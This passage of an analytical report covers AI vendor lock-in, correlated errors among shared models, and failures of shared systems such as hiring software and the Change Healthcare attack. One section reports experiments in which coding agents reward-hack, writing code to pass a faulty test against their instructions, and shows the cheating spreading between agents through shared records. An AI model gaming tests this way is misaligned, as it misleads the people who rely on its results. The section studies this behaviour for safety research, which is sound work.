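Spending on open-weight models is also concentrated. Chinese models received 89% of it, and one family, Moonshot's Kimi, received 61%. But the maker of an open-weight model has less power over its customers, because it can't withdraw files they have already downloaded. Customers can also change hosts, and Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some of these models. Changing hosts can still require some testing, because hosts may run slightly different versions of a model, for example by limiting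 how much text it can read at once.

### Several vendors, but one main model

At least half of the Ramp businesses that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid at least one AI vendor, so the share that paid both was at least

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%.

Login records from more than 20,000 organisations also show that most used more than one AI vendor in June 2026, according to Okta, a company that manages logins. But Okta counts Microsoft 365 and GitHub as AI platforms, so an office that uses Microsoft Word and ChatGPT could count as having two AI vendors.

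A firm that pays two vendors may still be unable to move its work from one to the other. Demirer and colleagues studied how firms divided their use among AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used a single model in a given month, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most firms that used several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their use. These data count models, not vendors, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. The data also leave out what these firms bought elsewhere.

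Switching seems fairly rare. BigDATAwire reports that Menlo Ventures found a vendor switching rate of 11% in its mid-2025 survey. If that is a yearly rate, it is close to the 8.4% of hospitals that changed records vendor in an average year.

Few customers switch AI vendors, but market shares can still move fast because the market is growing. Businesses' total spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. If every customer had kept its existing spending with the same vendor, that spending would make up only 19% of this year's total, and the other 81% would be new. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%, but if API spending grew as fast as the total, Google's revenue from it more than doubled. Changes in market share are therefore weak evidence that customers can leave easily.

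### Falling prices and open alternatives

Several forces work against lock-in. The OECD finds that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Over the same period, the number of companies developing them rose from 9 to 47. The number of companies with a model that offered the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually held that position for only a few months.

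Existing customers also benefit somewhat from this competition, because most firms that pay by the token pay a published price. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost nearly the same from every host. Klemperer's theory suggests that a vendor that has to charge old and new customers the same price can't easily exploit the old ones. Published prices protect large firms less, because they often negotiate their own contracts. A firm's total bill can also rise while prices fall, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

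Falling prices are consistent with strong lock-in. Klemperer's theory predicts low prices while vendors compete for customers they expect to keep, and most of this year's spending was new. Prices will be better evidence of lock-in once growth slows and vendors earn most of their revenue from existing customers.

The availability of open-weight models is stronger evidence against lock-in. The best of them trail the leading closed models by months, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar capability. A firm that doesn't need the newest model therefore has a cheaper alternative, which limits what a closed vendor can charge.

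Common interfaces also make models easier to replace. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, offers hundreds of them through a single interface and lets developers name a fallback model. It charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits.

### The costs of leaving, compared with health records

A hospital that replaces its record system has to convert data, rebuild connections and retrain staff. For a firm that replaces an AI model, the costs are different:

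- **Data conversion** is usually much cheaper. A model called through an API receives text and returns text, so the firm's records can stay in its own systems. An application that stores the records itself is closer to an EHR.
- **Integration** is cheap if the firm only sends requests through a common interface. It resembles EHR integration when the AI has to work with many internal systems, each of which the firm must test again with the new model.
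- **Staff training** probably costs less, since most chatbots work in similar ways and many firms already pay for two. Nobody seems to have measured the cost.
- **Regulatory re-approval** could be more of a burden than with EHRs. A hospital can buy a record system that is already certified, whereas a bank or medical-device maker may have to test and document a new model for each use. Evidence on what this costs is thin.
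- **Contract terms** tie down a firm that pays by the token very little. Larger firms may have negotiated contracts or made spending commitments, as hospitals do with record vendors. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, notes that they often buy models through cloud marketplaces, where the fees for moving data may also apply.

A firm that customises a closed model usually can't take the result to another vendor, so it has to repeat the work if it switches, much like a hospital replacing a record system it has adapted to its own routines. With an open-weight model, the firm can move the customised version to another host. Customised models are still uncommon. 观察者网 reports that 10% of AI developers gave a model further training in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners.

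### How experience with one model accumulates

A firm can become tied to an AI model even without changing it, because its staff learn what the model gets wrong and how to instruct it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of lock-in by modelling a downstream firm that adapts an established vendor's AI in one period and an entrant that offers a competing AI in the next.

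The firm chooses the quality *Q* of its application, which also determines how much customers use it. In the first period, adaptation costs

*cQ*² ÷ (1 + η),

where *c* sets the general level of costs and η is openness, meaning how much the vendor publishes or permits that makes its AI easier to adapt. Experience lowers the cost of staying in the second period by a factor of 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is first-period use and *k* measures how much the firm learns from each unit of it. But the firm can also reuse published tools and documentation with the entrant's AI, which lowers the cost of switching by a factor of 1 + η₁, where η₁ is first-period openness. If the two vendors charge the same fee and are otherwise equally open in the second period, the firm stays when

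*kQ*₁ ≥ η₁.

The established vendor has three strategies worth considering. It can "harvest" by charging a high fee with full openness and letting the firm leave later, "defend" by charging the high fee but restricting openness, or "dominate" by charging a low fee so that the firm uses the AI heavily and learns a lot about it. The table gives the vendor's profit over both periods, calculated from one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples. In that example, the firm earns 5 per unit of use before paying either the high fee of 2.5 or the low fee of 0.5.

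| Strategy | First-period fee | Firm's later choice | Profit if *k* = 0.1 | Profit if *k* = 0.2 | Profit if *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2.5 | Leaves | **7.8** | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Defend | 2.5 | Stays | 6.8 | **7.9** | 8.6 |
| Dominate | 0.5 | Stays | 5.1 | 7.2 | **9.0** |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer isn't worth the vendor's effort. As learning gets stronger, the vendor first restricts openness and then switches to a low fee, so a low price can be a way to build lock-in.

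Vertical integration, in which the vendor and the downstream firm become one company, removes the fee between them. The firm then adapts and uses the AI more, which builds experience faster. But in the main version of the model, the merged company has to use its own AI even if the entrant's is cheaper to adapt. Integration therefore helps customers when learning is strong but can hurt them when it is weak. In the same example, with *k* at 0.1, second-period use is 10.2 under integration and 14.1 for an independent firm that switches. With *k* at 0.2, integration raises it from 7.5 to 14.1.

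Model makers have already integrated on a large scale in programming. According to Menlo Ventures, their own coding agents took in $24 billion of the $34 billion businesses spent on AI coding tools. OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings is a looser link because, as far as outsiders know, Thrive can still use other vendors. Xu and colleagues find that integration does less harm when the merged company can use the rival AI for some of its work.

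The model assumes that competing AIs are about equally capable, but one vendor's new release may be so much better that customers switch to it even though they lose the benefit of their experience with another AI. Nobody has measured *k* for real firms. If much of what staff learn about one AI also applies to the next, the vendor will find it harder to keep its customers.

### Agents with permissions and memory

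AI agents could create stronger lock-in than chatbots because they accumulate access rights and working notes. Suppose an accounting practice has an agent that files returns for 400 clients, and the vendor stores the agent's notes on each client in a form that no other vendor's agent can read. If staff need half an hour per client to teach a new agent what was in the notes, at $100 an hour, switching costs $20,000. If the new vendor charges $200 a month less, the practice would need more than eight years to recover that money. If the practice kept the notes in its own files, the new agent could read them from the start.

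It therefore matters who runs the software that decides what each agent may do and which systems it can enter. Marshall reports that in August 2026, 26% of 169 organisations expected a model vendor's own service to be their main control system for agents by the end of the year. Another 33% expected to combine a vendor's service with outside software. Asked for their main concern about giving a model vendor this control, 28% named inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% named lock-in.

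These answers are expectations, and agents are too new for there to be data on how often firms replace them. The OECD warns that as agents become more integrated into firms' computer systems, security concerns could raise switching costs and push firms to buy AI and security products together. Agents are probably the part of AI most like EHRs in this respect, because a hospital's record system also holds both the information and the rules on who may use it.

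### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

The US Department of Defense took roughly eight months to replace Anthropic, an important AI vendor, in 2026. The Trump administration had barred the company from federal contracts in February after it refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had been the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks.

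On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal AI portal that already had Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). As of mid-September, it expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, in what officials described as a fast-tracked migration (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

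Accounts of the result conflict. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Palantir, a large military software supplier, has an interest in reassuring its customers. Toh and Mullins wrote two weeks later that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But those reports date from March, soon after the ban.

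The department doesn't appear to have published the cost. Even on the optimistic account, the move took much longer than changing the model name in a line of code, though it was fast compared with moving health records to a new system. In the hospital merger that Gaynor and colleagues studied, only a third of the acquired hospitals had the buyer's record system after three years. An ordinary company would have less money and fewer engineers for such a move, but it would rarely have to get a new model onto classified networks.

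### Applications are the closest match

In the AI market, the products most like EHRs are applications that hold a firm's records, especially when agents work inside them. Established software companies lead in several of these markets. Menlo Ventures puts their share of AI spending at 91% in IT and 68% in human resources, where their products often already hold the support tickets or employee files. In coding, where a firm can keep its files in a form that any tool can read, newer AI companies have 96% of the spending. This pattern is consistent with stored records making customers harder to win, though other differences between these markets may contribute.

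Microsoft is in a particularly strong position. The Decoder reports that 94% of the large companies in a16z's survey used Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Okta's data, Anthropic had more business accounts than any other new AI company, but fewer than half as many as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Many of those firms had Microsoft 365 long before it included AI, so the figures better measure how many customers Microsoft can reach than how many chose its AI.

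The market for AI models is concentrated, but customers can leave a model maker fairly easily, at least while good alternatives exist. Hosts fall somewhere in between, because a firm can often get the same model from another host but may have its data and other software in one cloud. An accounting practice could keep the same tax software for ten years while its seller changes the underlying model many times. The practice would bear little of the cost of those changes but have little say in them. Each new model would reach all the seller's customers at about the same time.

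## Theory and laboratory tests of correlated errors

Sharing a system makes failures happen together, even if it doesn't make them more common. Suppose each of ten accounting practices has a 1% chance that its tax software fails on a given day. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, whether the practices run ten systems or one. If they run ten systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they share one system, the chance is 1%, so all ten practices would lose their software together on three to four days a year, on average.

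### Fewer failures or smaller ones

A formula shows how much sharing spreads out the possible results. For *n* users with failure chance *p* and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number that fail (its average squared distance from the expected number) is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The correlation ρ is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when all users fail together or not at all. Each user adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, plus ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each of the other *n* − 1 users. With ten users, moving from separate systems (ρ = 0) to a shared one (ρ = 1) multiplies the variance by ten.

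A shared system may well be more reliable, because a large vendor can spend more on testing than a single practice can. The last column of the table assumes it fails a fifth as often.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared system | One shared system, five times as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one practice fails | 9.6% | 1% | 0.2% |
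| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 0.2% |

Over 1,000 days, the separate systems produce about 100 failures, mostly one at a time. The better shared system produces about 20, but all of them happen on the same two days, when every practice in the city stops.

The better choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of practices that fail. If ten failures do ten times the harm of one, the better shared system does a fifth as much harm on average. But clients of a failed practice can go to another one unless all ten fail at once. Suppose the harm therefore grows with the square of the number, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten together do 100. The average daily harm is then 0.109 units with separate systems and 0.2 with the better shared one. To match the separate systems, the shared one would have to be about nine times as reliable as each of them.

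The same correlation determines how much a group gains from pooling its judgements. A group of *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to only *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between AI agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different models. Ten agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters if they run the same model and 2.2 if they run different models.

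### What a pairwise correlation leaves out

For three or more users, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine the chance that everyone fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this old result from probability theory to AI models. One of Chen's examples is a common shock, an event with probability π that makes all users fail at once. On other occasions each user fails independently with probability *a*. The chance that all *n* fail is

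π + (1 − π)*aⁿ*.

However many users there are, this never falls below π.

Suppose that π and *a* are both 0.5%. Each practice then fails about 1% of the time, ρ is about 0.5, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.5%. Now suppose there is no common shock, but the risk they all face varies from day to day following a beta distribution. With the same *p* and ρ, the chance that all ten fail is only about 0.1%. A regulator who knew only *p* and ρ could misjudge that chance by a factor of five, so it is better to count joint failures directly.

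### How a more accurate algorithm can lower the total

So far the harm has come from breakdowns. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm while working normally, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm's own recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 40% of the time, swaps B and C 30% of the time, and swaps A and B the other 30%. A vendor's algorithm ranks them correctly 50% of the time and makes each swap 25% of the time, but it gives both firms the same list.

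If both firms use the algorithm, they hire C whenever it swaps B and C, which is 25% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, they hire C only when the first firm takes A (70%) and the second firm's recruiter has swapped B and C (30%), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. When the first firm wrongly takes B, the second firm gets A, whatever mistake its own recruiter makes. The two hires are worth 139.5 on average with separate recruiters and 137.5 with the better algorithm.

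Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm, as the average value of its own hire shows:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 69.8 | 68.1 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 71.9 | 68.8 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it, and each ends up with 68.8 instead of 69.8.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of recruiter accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second. Second, a firm choosing after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. The algorithm must also be only moderately better than the recruiters, because both firms gain from sharing one that is much better.

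The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers the total by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result also depends on the kinds of mistakes in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

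Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the loss for any number of firms. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) If no candidate has a negative value and rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the firms' own choices achieve at least half of the best possible total value. This guarantee still allows a 50% loss, so it is less reassuring than they suggest. The small losses in the worked examples are better grounds for thinking that the effect is usually minor.

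The argument also holds only if firms compete for the same thing. It could apply to banks choosing borrowers, or to roll-ups that use the same model to choose which practices to buy. It doesn't apply to tax returns, because one practice preparing a correct return doesn't prevent another from doing the same.

### Markets in which sharing helps applicants

With many firms, a shared algorithm hurts employers more but helps many applicants. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market in which applicants have preferences and can turn offers down. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff. If the firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get a job, so each applicant's best score determines whether they are hired. With enough firms, and if extreme errors are rare enough, the best scores separate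 strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly, so employers together hire nearly the right people even though each one judges badly.

If all firms share an algorithm, one unlucky score gets a strong applicant rejected everywhere. But anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can choose their favourite. Firms hire the same number of people whether they share an algorithm or use separate ones, as in the earlier example with 90 jobs. Sharing also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, since each application gets the same score.

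Hedden and Raghavan look for a way to get both benefits. They accept that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information than a single algorithm of the same quality, but point out that one system could combine all the algorithms into a joint ranking and do at least as well. An AI vendor could in principle do this by consulting several models before it answers, though they doubt whether it is feasible in practice. This approach would also leave every customer exposed to an outage at that vendor.

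### How often real models make the same mistakes

Researchers found shared errors in commercial AI before chatbots became common in business. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared the outcomes that several deployed systems produced for the same person or case. The areas it covered included image, language and speech recognition, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*. Outcomes were more alike than they would have been if the systems' errors were independent, and improving individual models mostly didn't change that. In skin diagnosis, dermatologists' errors partly predicted which cases the AI systems got wrong, so some of the overlap came from the cases themselves.

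Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of correlated errors in language models, reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

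When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 points on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

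The 60% figure is not the chance that two models fail together. It starts from questions that both got wrong and leaves out how common those questions are. It matters most to a firm that uses one model to check another. If the two behave like the average Helm pair, then when both misread a tax rule, the check will show no disagreement 60% of the time. (The same overlap makes AI judges too generous to models that resemble them.)

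Kim and colleagues also tested Peng and Garg's predictions by having 20 language models rate real résumés. They simulated 30 firms that each hired one of 60 applicants. When every firm used the same model, applicants got jobs they liked better, but firms missed more of the strongest candidates, as the theory predicts. Firms did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the models were accurate enough to make up for it.

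In another simulation, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants and the number of jobs didn't limit the offers. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the gap doesn't measure unfair exclusion. Field studies of hiring are better evidence of that.

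The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. If more accurate models still tend to make the same errors more often, errors are probably more correlated among today's models, but this can't be confirmed from the data.

### Hard questions look like shared blind spots

Two models can have correlated errors without sharing anything except the exam. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each of two models gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Within each half, their errors are independent. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions, so independent errors would make both wrong on 9%. In fact both are wrong on

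(0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 13%,

which gives a correlation of about 0.19.

A joint error on a hard tax return affects the client whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the error occurs because the return is difficult, moving half the practices to another vendor won't help much, but sending such returns to a human specialist might.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.)

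That result may not be reassuring about monoculture, because the method can also hide it. A question's difficulty for AI models can only be judged by how many of them get it wrong, so if they all share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated. A correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed.

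The Helm data therefore can't settle the matter. The Hugging Face data cover a wider range of models, which group more closely by developer than by skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture, but how large it is depends on how difficulty is defined. They prove that a sufficiently flexible definition can explain away any correlation.

### Errors in the answer key

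A wrong answer key makes good models appear to make mistakes on the same questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the question set behind the Helm data, reports that 374 of 5,984 questions, or about 6%, are flagged for an error in the key. Those questions appear much harder for AI models than the others.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 60 have a wrong answer key. Two strong models answer those 60 correctly and each make 40 independent mistakes on the rest. They share only about two actual mistakes, but the test marks both of them wrong on about 62 questions, and they give the same answer on at least 60 of those. Two weaker models with 400 mistakes each would share about 170 actual mistakes, so the wrong keys would matter much less. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the finding that accurate models have more similar errors.

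Chen's study of 67 models from 21 companies made this mistake. The original paper, from June 2026, counted 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) that every model got wrong, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. In a smaller group of 18 models, all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems (7.9%). On science questions without answer options, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 (12.7%), though at least one model had answered each of these questions correctly in multiple-choice form. Chen concluded that open-ended tasks expose blind spots that multiple-choice questions hide.

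In September, Chen published a correction, *CO · FAILURE* (2026). All 17 of the mathematics failures were errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors, for example because the reference answer was "864 inches²", which no model's response could match, and one was caused by a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 of 330. Most of the ten science questions made no sense without their answer options, and at least one model correctly answered each of 54 questions that did make sense without them. After better grading, every programming problem was also solved by at least one model. The only question that every model still failed was one of 124 multiple-choice questions, and independent raters judged it to be ambiguous.

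The corrected result is the best evidence against a blind spot common to all current models, at least on questions with checkable answers, but it is a limited guide to a trade with few vendors. Finding 0 in 330 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 in every million returns. With 67 models, at least one is likely to be right, but ten accounting practices might depend on only two or three models. Exam questions also don't test what happens when the law changes after all the models have finished training.

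### When one agent's cheating spreads to others

In all of these tests, the models worked separately. AI agents that read each other's work can also pass on errors, so one agent's failure can cause another's. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

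Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty and failed every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

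When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained a cheating submission labelled accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

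Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission, but the code also shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

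The cheating carried over to a second problem within the same conversation. On that problem, where the record was empty, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished (39% against 32%). Erasing an agent's working memory between jobs may therefore stop some of the cheating from spreading.

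Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one programming problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid controlled only the first cheater's position in the network. The spread also depended on the task, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

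Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already listed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The choice of model made the largest difference. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

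A trade that runs entirely on one model therefore gets that model's resistance to cheating, or its lack of it. Whether cheating can spread between firms is a separate question, because independent accounting practices don't normally let their agents read each other's files, even when they use the same vendor. A roll-up that keeps the work of 50 practices in one shared record would give its agents that access, and a badly written check on tax returns could then have the same effect as the faulty test.

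## Field records of shared systems that failed many users at once

The best-documented recent failures of shared systems lasted from a few hours to several months, depending largely on the kind of failure. In an outage, the vendor's service stops and can be repaired centrally. A faulty update breaks the customers' own computers, so somebody may have to repair each one. After an attack, the vendor also has to make sure the intruder is gone before it reconnects anyone. Wrong decisions that a shared system makes for many customers are the hardest failures to notice, because the system keeps running and each customer sees only its own results.

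### Rejected by every employer

Hiring software provides the best field evidence on shared wrong decisions. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

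Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in pymetrics' database. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. Positions received about 2,400 applications each, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rejected nearly everyone the models didn't recommend.

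Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the rates would have been about

0.418⁴ ≈ 3% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the rate of blanket rejection exceeded it for every number of applications. But only 522 people applied to ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from nearly 36,000 applicants.

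Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, but applicants rarely applied to two companies that shared a model. However, pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once could do badly with many employers for most of a year.

People rejected everywhere might have chosen unsuitable jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics rerun its models on a random sample of past applicants. The same game results always produce the same score, so the rerun shows what the software would have recommended if these people had applied elsewhere. It produced results for 939 applicants on 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

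People don't apply for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also tried a narrower set of models for each person. If Ann applied to a bank, and other applicants to that bank also applied to an insurer, the insurer's model counted as an option for Ann. People had an average of 145 models each. When the researchers drew at random from these options, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

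As with hard exam questions, the shared vendor may not explain all of this excess over chance. Some applicants may have been weaker candidates for most of these jobs, in which case separate vendors would also have rejected them repeatedly.

Bommasani and colleagues try to answer this with an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Blanket rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But those researchers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that make real rejections cluster, so the comparison is weaker evidence against pymetrics than it first appears.

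Data from one vendor also can't show whether a competitor would have recommended the people pymetrics rejected, who would have done the job well, or whom the employers hired. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that the study contains no causal evidence. Hedden and Raghavan add that passing an automated screen often does little for someone who doesn't get the job.

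The vendor's published averages also hid a problem in some positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A test that pools all of a vendor's customers can therefore miss failures at some of them.

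### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims and payments between health-care providers and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024).

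In February 2022, the Justice Department sued to stop UnitedHealth Group, which runs one of the largest American health insurers, from buying Change Healthcare for $13 billion. It argued that UnitedHealth could use sensitive claims data on hundreds of millions of Americans to reduce competition in health insurance. A judge rejected the suit that September because the government had failed to show that the deal would probably harm competition (Associated Press, *Judge outlines holes in DOJ suit to stop UnitedHealth deal*, 2022). The judge did order the sale of ClaimsXten, a claims-payment software business (Fox Business, *Court rejects DOJ's request to halt UnitedHealth's merger with Change Healthcare*). UnitedHealth completed the purchase on 3 October (Minnesota Star Tribune, *UnitedHealth Group completes $13 billion deal to acquire Change Healthcare*, 2022).

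On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the intruders then moved through Change's systems, copied data and, on 21 February, encrypted the systems so that Change couldn't use them (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). UnitedHealth then disconnected Change's data centres. Witty said there was no evidence that the attack had spread to any other organisation, and that he had decided to pay a ransom.

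Providers therefore lost the service without losing their own computers. Nearly 1,000 hospitals answered the American Hospital Association's survey between 9 and 12 March:

- 94% reported a financial effect, and 82% reported an effect on their cash flow. Among that 82%, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more.
- 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said that patients had trouble getting care because of delays in steps such as insurers' approval of treatment.

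Doctors' practices had similar problems. In the American Medical Association's *Physicians struggle to keep practices afloat after Change cyberattack*, an informal survey from late March and early April, 36% of respondents reported suspended claim payments and 32% couldn't submit claims. Practices with ten or fewer doctors seemed especially hard hit. Organisations in trouble were probably more likely to answer each survey, so the percentages may overstate how widespread the damage was.

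Some services recovered much faster than others. By 7 March, 15 days after the encryption, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. By 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, medical claims were flowing at near-normal levels, partly because providers had moved to other routes, but Change's own payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level.

By 20 March, the federal government had issued $2.5 billion in advance payments to providers that needed cash, according to SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024). By 26 April, UnitedHealth had advanced them more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans.

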